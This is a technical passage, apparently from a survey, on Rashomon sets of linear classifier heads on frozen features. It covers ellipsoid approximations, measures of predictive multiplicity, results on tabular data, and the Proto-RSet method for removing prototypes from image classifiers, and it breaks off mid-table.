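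The matrix H then has 20.3, 20.3 and 0.3 on its diagonal, 20 in the two entries that link shape and background, and zeros elsewhere. The best head is (0.496, 0.496, 0), with a loss of 0.149. The shape-only head (1, 0, 0) has a squared error of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1, so its loss is 0.3. The background-only head (0, 1, 0) has the same loss. Both heads are in the set because their loss is 0.151 above the minimum, which is within the slack.

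| Input | Features | Scores in the set | Shape-only head | Background-only head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (1, 1, 0) | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow on patchy grass | (1, 0.8, 0) | 0.89 ± 0.15 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cow on sand | (1, −1, 0) | 0 ± 1.15 | 1 | −1 |
| Graininess only | (0, 0, √2) | 0 ± 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Very grainy cow on grass | (1, 1, √2) | 0.99 ± 1.16 | 1 | 1 |

All heads in the set agree on the cow on patchy grass, which is ambiguous under Cover's definition. The cow on sand and the input with only graininess have exactly the same range of scores. However, the shape-only and background-only heads conflict on the cow on sand, because the two concepts give different answers there, while both heads are undecided on the other input, which is just new. The grainy cow on grass resembles the moonlit cow discussed earlier. It is a cow under both concepts, but the formula classifies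 it as ambiguous because the set also includes heads with a large negative weight on graininess.

The heads at the ends of each range are more informative than its width. For the cow on sand, they are (1.07, −0.08, 0) and (−0.08, 1.07, 0), which are almost the shape-only and background-only heads. For the graininess-only input, they are (0.50, 0.50, 0.82) and (0.50, 0.50, −0.82). These differ only in whether graininess counts for or against "cow", and no training example supports either. We can interpret these heads because we named the features. The entries of a real network's feature vector have no names, and H does not show which directions are concepts and which are noise.

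Changing the slack θ does not separate the two kinds of disagreement here. An input x becomes ambiguous once θ reaches (ŵ·x)²/(xᵀH⁻¹x), which is 19.9 for the cow on grass, 7.5 for the cow on patchy grass, 0.147 for the grainy cow and 0 for the cow on sand. The single-feature heads enter the set at θ = 0.151, so any slack large enough to include them also makes the grainy cow ambiguous.

The example also shows how much the set depends on the convention for choosing θ. A slack of 0.2 is 1% of the loss of a head whose weights are all zero, which is 20, but 134% of the lowest loss. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, mostly admit models with a loss up to 1% above the minimum, which in our example would be a slack of 0.0015. The cow on sand would still be ambiguous, with scores of 0 ± 0.10, but the heads that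 disagree about it would differ only slightly from the half-and-half head. Both single-feature heads would be excluded, even though they classify every training photograph correctly. A percentage of the lowest loss is an especially awkward measure of slack for heads on frozen features, because they can often fit a few labels so closely that the lowest loss is near zero.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the slack from a reference model with satisfactory performance instead of from the best one. Semenova and colleagues also mention starting from a particular model of interest and calculating how much slack it needs. The shape-only head needs a slack of 0.151.

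### Typical heads and extreme heads

The most extreme heads in the set determine the ends of the interval, and such heads are very unusual when there are many features. If we draw a head with p weights uniformly from the ellipsoid, the standard deviation of its score on x is the half-width of the interval divided by √(p + 2). That is 45% of the half-width for three weights and less than 4% for 768.

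Suppose the heads in the set use 768 features and their scores for an input span 0.2 ± 1.15. The input is ambiguous because the range includes zero. But the midpoint is nearly five standard deviations from zero, measured over heads drawn at random from the set, so almost no such head would give the other label.

This happens even though most random heads are far from ŵ. The volume of a ball grows as the p-th power of its radius, so when p is large, most of the volume lies near the surface. With 768 weights, half of the heads in the set use more than 99.8% of the slack, but they use it in directions that barely change the score at x. Training a handful of heads and comparing their predictions could therefore easily miss a disagreement that the formula finds directly.

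### Logistic loss

Most classifiers use the logistic loss, for which the Rashomon set is not exactly an ellipsoid. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) approximates the set by drawing many weight vectors around the best one, discarding those with too high a loss, and fitting an ellipsoid to the rest with principal component analysis.

Later work uses the curvature of the loss instead. Let L(w) be the logistic loss defined earlier, summed over the training examples, plus the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². A second-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with a quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature at ŵ. The slope at the minimum is zero, which leaves

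L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), with H = XᵀWX + λI

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at ŵ. W is a diagonal matrix with one entry per training example, s(1 − s), where s is the probability of "cow" that the best head gives for that example. The approximate Rashomon set is the ellipsoid ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ θ, and the scores on a new input fill the interval

ŵ·x ± √(2θ · xᵀH⁻¹x)

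The factor of 2 comes from the ½ in the expansion. It is absent for ridge regression because we wrote the squared loss without a ½, so its second derivative is twice XᵀX + λI.

In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) derived this interval to advise people whom a model has turned down, for example for a loan. They look for the smallest change to an applicant's features that would lead every model in the ellipsoid to approve the application, so the lower end of the interval must exceed the approval threshold. They apply the same formula to neural networks by freezing everything except the last layer, and Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) do the same for image classifiers in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. Inverting H takes on the order of p³ operations but is done only once. Each new input then takes about p² operations, or some 590,000 for 768 features.

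The formula depends on how the loss is scaled. If the loss is an average over n examples instead of a sum, XᵀWX must be divided by n. Turbal and colleagues define the loss as an average but omit this division from their expression for H.

Unlike in ridge regression, the width depends on the labels, through W. A training example to which the best head assigns a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 in H, while one with a score of 5 on the correct side, a probability of 99.3%, has a weight of 0.0066. If the head fits all the examples confidently, they contribute little to H, and the ellipsoid becomes large. That confidence does not depend on whether a second concept would explain the labels equally well.

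### How good the approximation is

The quadratic approximation matches the loss near ŵ but can be badly wrong further away. Consider one training example with a score of 5 on the correct side, where the loss is nearly flat. If we change the head so that the score becomes −5, the approximation gives a loss of 0.41 on this example, while the true loss is 5.0. In such directions, the ellipsoid includes heads that misclassify training examples and don't belong in the Rashomon set. In the opposite direction, where correct scores rise further, the logistic loss grows more slowly than the quadratic, so the ellipsoid can leave out heads that belong in the set.

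Zhong and colleagues measured the error for generalized additive models, which become linear classifiers once each feature is divided into bins, on four tabular datasets covering criminal reoffending, credit risk, diabetes and intensive care. They started from the Hessian ellipsoid and adjusted its centre and shape by gradient descent to make it as large as possible while keeping almost all of it inside the true set. They then scaled the competing approximations to the same volume, drew 10,000 models from each and calculated the share whose true loss was within the limit.

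The adjusted ellipsoid did best, and the unadjusted Hessian ellipsoid came second, ahead of a sphere and of ellipsoids fitted to models trained on random subsamples. The Hessian ellipsoid did better as the slack grew, sometimes coming close to the adjusted one, even though the set then reaches further from ŵ. Zhong and colleagues equalised the volumes, so the comparison tests the ellipsoid's shape but not whether a given slack produces the right size.

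They also calculated how far the adjusted ellipsoid would have to stretch in each dimension for its surface to lie outside the true set. For models with losses up to 10% above the lowest, the required stretch ranged from about 5% on the credit data to 12% on the diabetes data. An error of 5% per dimension would be unimportant for the range of scores, but in 768 dimensions it would change the volume by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. The tested models were also much smaller than a typical head on frozen features, with at most a few dozen weights and between 768 and 24,508 training examples. When there are more weights than labels, how well the ellipsoid works depends largely on the size of the penalty.

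Turbal and colleagues checked their recommendations against near-optimal neural networks, generated by retraining from new random seeds and by perturbing the weights in two ways. On the credit data, all their recommendations based on real training examples held for every network in all three collections. For T:Rex, a rival method that measures stability by how much predictions vary, the corresponding shares were 83%, 1% and 0%. This is encouraging, especially since retraining changes the features as well as the head. However, Turbal and colleagues had tuned the slack on validation data to make the recommendations robust. The result therefore shows that a suitably large ellipsoid covers the models they tested, but not whether an ellipsoid with a slack chosen in advance would match the Rashomon set.

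We can easily check whether the ellipsoid is wrong about a single head, because calculating the head's true loss takes one pass over the training data. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), for instance, tests its recommendations on 50 linear models drawn from a "filtered" version of the ellipsoid. For an input that the formula marks as ambiguous, we can compute the head at the dissenting end of the interval and check whether its true loss is within the slack. If it is, the disagreement is real; otherwise, the convex optimisation described earlier gives the exact ends of the interval.

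### Comparison with a Bayesian last layer

The same matrix can also be derived using Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian last layer also keeps the features frozen, but treats the head's weights as uncertain. It starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the labels to obtain a posterior distribution.

The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a head assigns to the labels. The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ for each weight. The penalised loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant. A Rashomon set with slack θ consists of the heads whose posterior density is at least e^(−θ) times the maximum, or 13.5% of the maximum when θ = 2.

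The Laplace approximation, the usual shortcut, applies the same second-order expansion as before and gives a Gaussian posterior with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The score of an input x then has a standard deviation of √(xᵀH⁻¹x), and scores in the Rashomon set extend √(2θ) standard deviations on either side of the mean, so a slack of θ = 2 allows two standard deviations each way. Sampling from the exact posterior instead can be slow. Zhong and colleagues tried it for logistic regression as another way to collect good models, but gave up because producing enough samples took more than six hours.

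For ridge regression, the posterior covariance is s²H⁻¹, where s² is the assumed variance of the label noise, and the analyst must choose s² instead of θ. In the illustration above, the average squared error of the best head suggests a variance of 0.005. At that value, the posterior density of the shape-only head is less than a millionth of the maximum, because averaging two noisy features predicts the labels slightly but consistently better than using one. With a variance of 1, the range of ±1.15 for the cow on sand is less than half a standard deviation. Whether the shape-only head is plausible under the posterior thus depends on the assumed noise variance, just as its membership in the Rashomon set depends on the slack.

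The two approaches differ more in high dimensions. The loss of a head drawn from the Gaussian posterior is on average about p/2 above the minimum, where p is the number of weights, or 384 for 768 weights. Almost none of these heads are in a Rashomon set with a slack of 2, although for any single input the range of scores in that set covers 95% of the posterior scores. A head's excess loss can be small in each direction and still add up to a large total over 768 directions.

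A posterior also gives each label a probability, while the Rashomon set treats all its members alike. The probabilities help with inputs such as the one with a range of 0.2 ± 1.15, where the dissenting heads are rare. They do not help distinguish concept ambiguity from novelty, because the cow on sand and the graininess-only input have the same mean score, zero, and the same standard deviation under the posterior, so both come out as 50% likely to be a cow.

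## Measuring disagreement among near-optimal linear classifiers

The range of scores on one input shows whether the heads in a Rashomon set can disagree about that input. Researchers have proposed several measures of disagreement over a whole dataset, and these can give very different impressions of the same Rashomon set.

### Ambiguity rate and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues start from a baseline head h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy, and a Rashomon set R of heads whose error rate is at most θ above the baseline's. For n inputs they define

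ambiguity rate = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{h in R} 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max_{h in R} (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. For the ambiguity rate, a different head may contradict the baseline on each input. For discrepancy, a single head has to do all the contradicting, so discrepancy can never exceed the ambiguity rate.

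Suppose a Rashomon set contains just four heads. They use the animal and background features from the original cow example, plus graininess, which is 0 in every training photograph. The weights on these three features are (2.5, 1.5, 0) for the baseline, (4, 0, 0) for the animal head, (0, 4, 0) for the background head and (2.5, 1.5, −5) for a head that counts graininess against "cow". All four give a score of 4 to every training cow on grass and −4 to every training camel on sand, so they fit equally well. The table lists the probability of "cow", 1/(1 + exp(−score)), that each head gives to five new photographs. The last two columns contain measures explained below.

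| Photograph | Baseline | Animal | Background | Anti-grain | Viable prediction range | Rashomon Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Camel on sand | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Cow on sand | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 1.83 |
| Camel on grass | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.98 | 1.83 |
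| Grainy cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.98 | 1.39 |

For each of the last three photographs, at least one head disagrees with the baseline's label, so the ambiguity rate is 60%. The background head disagrees with the baseline on two photographs, the most of any head, so the discrepancy is 40%. The grainy cow and the cow on sand both count equally toward the ambiguity rate, although only the cow on sand is a case of concept ambiguity.

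Marx and colleagues calculate both measures on the training data, where the labels limit how much two heads can disagree. If two heads label an input differently, one of them is wrong. The discrepancy is therefore at most the sum of their error rates, which is at most θ plus twice the baseline's error rate. In the cow example this limit is zero, because all four heads classify every training photograph correctly. It doesn't apply to the new photographs, which have no labels, so we don't know the heads' error rates on them.

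### Measures based on probabilities

Two heads can agree on every label and still give very different probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines the viable prediction range of an input as the lowest and highest probability that models in the Rashomon set give it. The paper also adapts the ambiguity rate and discrepancy by counting a conflict whenever a probability differs from the baseline's by at least δ. With δ = 20 percentage points, the animal head conflicts with the baseline on two photographs, even though the two heads agree on every label. The viable prediction range is related to "tethered hacking intervals", which, according to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), measure the range of a statistic across a Rashomon set.

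The opposite problem occurs near the threshold. Heads that give probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 contradict each other's labels but barely differ. To avoid exaggerating such cases, Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure from information theory. Imagine that someone secretly picks a head from the set and then draws a label for one photograph at random, using the probabilities that this head gives. The label may reveal something about which head they picked. We can treat this as a noisy channel, with the choice of head as its input and the label as its output. The capacity C of the channel is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the label can carry on average about the choice of head:

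C(x) = max_P min_q average over h from P of KL(h(x) ‖ q)

Here P is a probability distribution over heads, h(x) is the class probabilities that head h gives to input x, and q is a probability distribution that acts as the centre of the h(x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Rashomon Capacity is 2^C, which equals 1 if all heads give identical probabilities and equals the number of classes if, for every class, some head is certain of that class.

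The image of the cow on sand has a capacity of 0.87 bits, which gives a Rashomon Capacity of 1.83, close to the maximum of 2. The grainy cow image has a Rashomon Capacity of only 1.39, because even the head that disagrees gives "cow" a probability of 27%. Hsu and Calmon warn that the measure can look small even when the probabilities differ considerably.

They also prove that, with c classes, at most c models from the Rashomon set are needed to determine an input's Rashomon Capacity, however large the set is. With two classes, these are the models at the ends of the viable prediction range. For a linear head, the ends of the score interval from the previous section therefore give both the viable prediction range and the Rashomon Capacity.

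All these measures depend on the most extreme heads. Obscurity, which *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) takes from Cavus and Biecek, instead averages over the set. It is the share of the other models that contradict the baseline on an input, and it equals one third for each of the last three photographs in the table. If we added a thousand heads almost identical to the baseline, obscurity for those photographs would fall to about 0.1%, while the other measures would barely change.

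### Computing the measures for linear classifiers

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) divides the methods for studying a Rashomon set into enumerating its members, sampling from it, and searching it for models with a chosen property. Linear heads have continuous weights, so nobody can enumerate them, but searching works well for them.

To test whether an input is ambiguous, Marx and colleagues look for the head with the fewest training mistakes among all heads that classify that input differently from the baseline. The input is ambiguous if that head's error rate is within θ of the baseline's. The search doesn't depend on θ, so one search per input gives the ambiguity rate for every value of θ.

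Since minimising the number of mistakes is not a convex problem, they use mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training example has a variable lᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and a constraint

M · lᵢ ≥ γ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)

where γ is a small positive number, such as 0.0001, and M is large enough that the constraint always holds when lᵢ = 1. If the head classifies the example correctly with a score of at least γ, lᵢ can be 0. Otherwise it must be 1, so minimising the sum of the lᵢ minimises the number of mistakes. (The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, which allows us to calculate a suitable M.) A further constraint forces the head to contradict the baseline on the chosen input. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower bounds on the number of mistakes, and these translate into bounds on the ambiguity rate.

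A second program calculates discrepancy by maximising the number of inputs that receive conflicting predictions, subject to a limit on mistakes. It must be solved again for each value of θ. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) argues that these programs are slow and work only for linear classifiers.

For probabilities, Watson-Daniels and colleagues repeatedly fit a logistic regression constrained to give a particular input a probability of at least p, or at most p. They try 11 values of p between 0.01 and 0.99 for each input. For a linear head, "at least p" means w·x ≥ log(p/(1 − p)), which is a linear constraint, so the problem stays convex. If the best head that meets the constraint has a loss within the slack, the viable prediction range extends to p. This method fixes how far the score moves and calculates the slack required, which reverses the score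 interval calculation in the previous section. Discrepancy again requires integer variables, because it involves counting conflicts.

### Results on tabular data

Marx and colleagues published the first exact measurements of this disagreement in 2019. They used eight United States datasets on recidivism and failure to appear in court, each with 18 to 22 features and between 5,380 and 114,522 examples. With a slack of one percentage point in the error rate, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions, depending on the dataset. In one dataset on violent crime, 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians received conflicting predictions.

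In 2022, Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied seven datasets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The first two rows below are from Marx and colleagues and the others from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who used a slack of 1% in the logistic loss.

| Data and method | What counts as a conflict | Ambiguity rate | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest, exact search | Different label | 44% | 17% |
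| Rearrest, 1,100 logistic regressions | Different label | 10% | 7% |
| Rearrest, constrained search | Probability differs by 20 points | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Breast cancer, constrained search | Probability differs by 20 points | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Apnea, constrained search | Probability differs by 20 points | 95.8% | 1.2% |

In the first row, the best linear classifier misclassifies 32.7% of the training data, so the discrepancy could have been as high as 66%. The head with the 17% discrepancy also disagrees with the baseline on 15.1% of the test data, so in this case the disagreement extends to people outside the training set.

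The two measures differ widely on the apnea data. For almost every patient, some near-optimal head changes the baseline's risk estimate by 20 points, but no single near-optimal head does so for more than 1.2% of patients. A developer who compared the baseline with any one of these heads would therefore think the choice of model hardly mattered.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also varied artificial datasets with two features to find sources of multiplicity. When they increased the spread within each class so that the classes overlapped more, the ambiguity rate rose from 1% to 21%. Outliers near the boundary were more often ambiguous than outliers far from it. Members of a minority group with a different pattern of features were more often ambiguous than members of the majority.

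*Data as a Lever* (2025) compares slightly different versions of a dataset under the same loss threshold. More overlap between classes can then raise a model's loss above the threshold, which shrinks the Rashomon set and can only reduce the ambiguity rate. The earlier, seemingly opposite pattern arises when researchers choose a new threshold for each task, as they usually do. Neither result helps much when there are more features than labels, because every new input in general position is then ambiguous however much the classes overlap.

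### Weight perturbation and dropout

For whole neural networks, researchers use approximate searches. Hsu and Calmon use a method called adversarial weight perturbation, which starts from a trained network. For each input and each class, they change the weights in small steps that raise the probability of that class, until the loss exceeds the limit. They tested the method on three tabular datasets and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It found higher Rashomon Capacities than training 100 networks from different random starting weights did.

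Applying the same recipe to a linear head can miss a lot of disagreement. The steps that raise the score of x fastest add multiples of x to the weights, but they may also raise the loss quickly. In the three-feature ridge example of the previous section, scores in the Rashomon set span 0.99 ± 1.16 for the very grainy cow on grass. Moving the weights along x reaches only 0.99 ± 0.20 before the loss reaches its allowed limit, because it also changes the weights on shape and background, which the training data constrain tightly. The best direction, H⁻¹x, changes almost only the weight on graininess. We can calculate that direction exactly for a linear head, so the cruder search is unnecessary.

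*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes a much faster method. It multiplies each trained weight by a random factor and keeps the new model if its loss exceeds the trained model's by no more than the slack θ. In Bernoulli dropout, the factor is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. In Gaussian dropout, it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α. For ridge regression on uncorrelated features of unit length, the expected increase in loss is (1 + λ)p‖ŵ‖² for Bernoulli dropout, with α in place of p for Gaussian dropout. The probability that the new model falls outside the Rashomon set is at most this expected increase divided by θ.

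The paper compares the methods on six tabular datasets with 5 to 104 features, using networks with one hidden layer. Dropout usually found more disagreement than retraining from new random seeds, and Gaussian dropout was 29 to 306 times faster. On the bank marketing and mammography datasets, dropout found many conflicting predictions where retraining found almost none. Weight perturbation found the most disagreement but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout.

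Checking each model's loss is essential. On credit-approval data, including models outside the Rashomon set inflated one estimate of score variance 18-fold.

Dropout does not always find more disagreement than retraining. For logistic regression on income data, the two methods produced largely overlapping sets of weights. For large image networks, retraining found more disagreement, because dropout only produces models close to the network it starts from.

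Both methods are poorly suited to a linear head on frozen features. The logistic loss with a penalty on large weights has a single minimum, so if we train the head to convergence, every random seed gives the same head and retraining shows no disagreement. Dropout never changes a weight that is zero. In the three-feature example, the best head is (0.496, 0.496, 0), so dropout could not reveal that the grainy cow is ambiguous. Bernoulli dropout also could not find the shape-only head (1, 0, 0), because removing the background weight without raising the shape weight to compensate increases the loss by 5.0, which is 25 times the slack.

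### Why random heads understate disagreement

Calculating the ambiguity rate, discrepancy, viable prediction range or Rashomon Capacity from only some members of the Rashomon set gives a lower bound, because the missing members can only add disagreement. A biased sample can, however, make averages such as obscurity either too high or too low. For example, Marx and colleagues produced the 1,100 logistic regressions in the table by varying only the type and strength of the penalty on the weights, and found an ambiguity rate of 10% instead of 44%. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the baselines also differed, but the gap is large.

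As the previous section showed, even heads drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid rarely give scores near the extremes when there are many weights. If we draw 100 heads with 20 weights each, the highest score they give an input is typically about halfway from the centre of the interval to its upper end. With 768 weights, it is 9% of the way, and drawing a million heads raises this to only 17%. For the input in the previous section with scores of 0.2 ± 1.15, we would have to draw about 1.7 million heads on average to find one that gives the other label.

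Two studies from 2025 found related problems with using Rashomon sets to look for fairer decisions. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) treat any assignment of yes-or-no predictions to N people as a model. If someone's estimated probability of a positive outcome is p, reversing the best prediction for that person lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N. The Rashomon set contains every combination of reversals that lowers expected accuracy by at most θ in total. They measured the gap between two groups' positive prediction rates for the combination of reversals that minimises it, for 950 combinations drawn at random from the set, and for logistic regressions with randomly varied settings.

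On German Credit and a health dataset, the best combination removed the gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the Adult income data, removing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Randomly drawn models were far less fair at the same slack, presumably because reversals that narrow the gap and reversals that widen it largely cancel out. Sampling did help on German Credit with a slack of two points, where the fairest 2.5% of sampled models reduced the gap by at least 46%. The Rashomon set in this study includes predictions that no linear classifier could produce, so the logistic regressions may have done worse partly because they are linear. The uniform random draws come from the same set as the optimum, so they are better evidence about sampling.

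Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, study decisions about scarce places, such as enrolment in a healthcare programme. If 25 people are all qualified for 10 places, there are over 3.2 million equally good ways to choose among them. In a healthcare case study, selections from sampled near-optimal models did not represent the full range of equally good selections and left out many less discriminatory ones. Jain and colleagues attribute this to sampling, to always choosing the people with the best scores, and to biases in the data that affect every near-optimal model. A perfect search of the Rashomon set would solve only the sampling problem.

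Some evidence also suggests that small samples of models can be good enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares small collections of models with about 2 million decision trees enumerated by the program TreeFARMS. The small collections had nearly the same ambiguity rates, as long as their models differed in both training data and parameters. Hsu and Calmon similarly found that 10 carefully chosen networks captured most of the variation among 163 on recidivism data, although the 163 were themselves a sample. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports ambiguity rates of up to about 50% among retrained networks. The rates levelled off at a moderate slack, and larger collections of near-optimal models did not necessarily have higher rates.

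An estimate can level off, however, before the sample has captured most of the disagreement. In the ellipsoid with 768 weights, going from 100 random heads to 200 widens the range of scores by about a tenth. Someone might conclude that the range had almost converged, when the sample still misses more than 90% of the full range. The comparison with the enumerated trees is more convincing because it has an independent reference, but it concerns decision trees rather than linear heads with hundreds of weights.

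### Applying the measures to frozen features

The methods for linear classifiers work unchanged for a head on frozen features, because the head takes the network's outputs as input like any other columns of data. Checking whether an input is ambiguous becomes easier if some head fits every label and we set θ = 0. The input is then ambiguous whenever two lists of linear inequalities, one for each possible label of that input, both have a solution. A linear program can check this quickly, without integer variables. Calculating the discrepancy on unlabelled data still requires an integer variable for each input.

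The published numbers are a much weaker guide to classifiers on frozen features. Most come from tabular datasets with at most about a hundred features and many more examples than features, and the best linear classifier on the recidivism data gets about a third of the labels wrong. A linear classifier on frozen features often has more weights than labeled examples and classifies every training example correctly.

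With 100 labelled inputs whose 768-dimensional feature vectors are in general position, a slack of one mistake gives an ambiguity rate of 100% and a discrepancy of 1% on the training data. This is because, for each label, some head gets only that label wrong, and the slack excludes any head that gets two wrong. On new inputs, both measures can be 100% even with no slack. A single head can fit all 100 labels and contradict the baseline on up to 668 new inputs, because the total number of inputs is then no more than the 768 features.

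Like the pattern Rashomon ratio, these percentages would be the same for any labels. To get more informative values, we have to limit the size of the weights or measure the slack with a penalised loss, and the result then depends on the limit we choose. Marx and colleagues plot both measures against the slack instead of reporting them at a single value, which shows how the measures depend on it. For frozen features, plotting them against the penalty strength would also help.

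## Computing and editing the set for image classifiers

We can also use the ellipsoid to check whether a head could fit the labels without using a particular feature. For example, if a skin-cancer classifier responds partly to the skin around a lesion, a doctor might want to know whether an equally good classifier could avoid using that skin. Donnelly and colleagues built Proto-RSet for such questions, a program that computes the Rashomon set of an image classifier's last layer and lets the user remove features from it.

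### A classifier built from example patches

Proto-RSet works on prototypical-part networks, which classify a picture by comparing parts of it with patches of training pictures. These networks have three components:

- The backbone, a large convolutional network, turns the picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
- The prototype layer contains m prototypes, each of which is a vector assigned to one class. It compares each prototype with every region and outputs the highest similarity, so a picture becomes a list of m numbers.
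- The last layer computes a weighted sum of these similarities for each class and converts the sums into probabilities.

During training, each prototype is replaced by the most similar patch from the training pictures, which lets users see what it responds to.

Donnelly and colleagues freeze the backbone and the prototypes, so the m prototype similarities are frozen features and the last layer is a linear head. The Hessian ellipsoid described earlier approximates the head's Rashomon set. In most of their experiments, the slack θ is 10% of the lowest loss.

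The Hessian can be very large when there are many classes. With 200 bird species and ten prototypes for each, a head has 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 weights, so its Hessian has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype affect only the score of its own class, so a picture's auklet score can't rise because the picture fails to resemble an albatross prototype. This leaves 2,000 weights and a Hessian with 4 million entries.

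According to the paper, the restriction reduces the memory needed from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes. At four bytes per entry, the correct figures are 640 gigabytes and 16 megabytes, so the published figures appear to be in bits. The reduction is 40,000-fold either way. However, a prototype that seems indispensable under this restriction might be dispensable if heads could also use negative evidence.

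The paper also explains how to sample unrestricted heads without storing the full Hessian, since sampling requires only the curvature of the loss along one direction at a time. For each training picture, this curvature is the variance of the changes in class scores caused by moving in that direction, weighted by the current class probabilities.

### Sampling a head and removing a prototype

To sample a head, the program picks a random direction d and a random number κ between 0 and 1, and moves from the best head ŵ to

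ŵ + d · √(2κθ / dᵀHd)

Under the quadratic approximation, this head's loss exceeds the minimum by κθ, so κ is the fraction of the slack θ that the head uses.

This sample, like the random samples in the previous section, will understate disagreement if all directions are equally likely. In the three-feature ridge example, the ellipsoid has two long axes with a half-length of 0.82 and a short one with a half-length of 0.07. Moving equally along all three axes reaches the surface after only 0.07 along each. Most random directions have a component along the short axis, so the sampled heads differ little along the long axes, where most of the disagreement is.

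To remove prototype j, the program keeps only the heads with w_j = 0. These heads lie on a hyperplane, and the intersection of a hyperplane and an ellipsoid is a smaller ellipsoid, so the user can remove another prototype the same way. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, every head in the set uses prototype j, and the program warns the user.

We can derive the condition for a single removal from the range of scores on one input. The weight w_j is the score of an imaginary input whose j-th feature is 1 and whose other features are 0. Within the set, it therefore ranges over ŵ_j ± √(2θ(H⁻¹)_jj), where (H⁻¹)_jj is the j-th diagonal entry of H⁻¹. This range includes zero if

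ŵ_j² / (2(H⁻¹)_jj) ≤ θ

The left side is how much the loss rises if we remove the prototype and reoptimize all the other weights. The formula requires H to be invertible, and a penalty on large weights guarantees this. For networks trained without a penalty, Turbal and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H. The size of that multiple can affect which features appear dispensable.

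In the ridge example (where the formula has no factor of 2), removing the background feature raises the loss by 0.147, which is within the slack of 0.2. The weight on shape rises from 0.496 to 0.985 to compensate. Removing shape instead raises the loss by the same amount, but removing both raises it by nearly 20. A classifier therefore needs at least one of the two features to fit the labels, and either is enough.

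We would expect this pattern if the labels did not determine which of two concepts was meant. However, two prototypes that show the same bird's beak would also produce it, so someone still has to look at the patches.

The changes in a real network can be just as large. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, the weight on another rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

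Users can also set a minimum weight for a prototype. The heads that satisfy this condition form only part of an ellipsoid, which makes later edits harder, so the program applies such requirements after all removals. It then solves a convex problem to find the best head that meets them, and checks whether that head is in the set.

### Speed and accuracy

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six backbones for each (18 combinations). They used 72 GPU hours to tune and train the original network for each combination. Computing the Rashomon set then took less than 20 minutes in every case.

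They next removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network, one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Setting the unwanted weights to zero without adjusting the others reduced accuracy. Refitting the last layer without the removed prototypes also preserved accuracy but took far longer. The ellipsoid's main advantage over refitting is therefore speed, which matters if a user wants to try many edits.

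These removals were a fairly easy test. The bird networks started training with at least eight prototypes for each of 200 species, so other prototypes could often replace the ones removed.

### Removing planted colour patches

For a user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each. They added no squares to photographs of the other 100 species. They trained several networks on these photographs and chose one with a large gap between training and validation accuracy, which suggested that it relied on the squares. Some of its prototypes showed only a coloured patch, which confirmed this.

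They then asked people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured patch. Of the 51 people who completed the task, they excluded 20 who had found too few of these prototypes or had removed more than two prototypes from pictures without a patch. The remaining 31 removed an average of 80.8 of the network's 1,509 prototypes. The task took them 33.6 minutes on average, including 2.1 minutes of computation.

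The researchers then applied three other methods to the same lists of removals:

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
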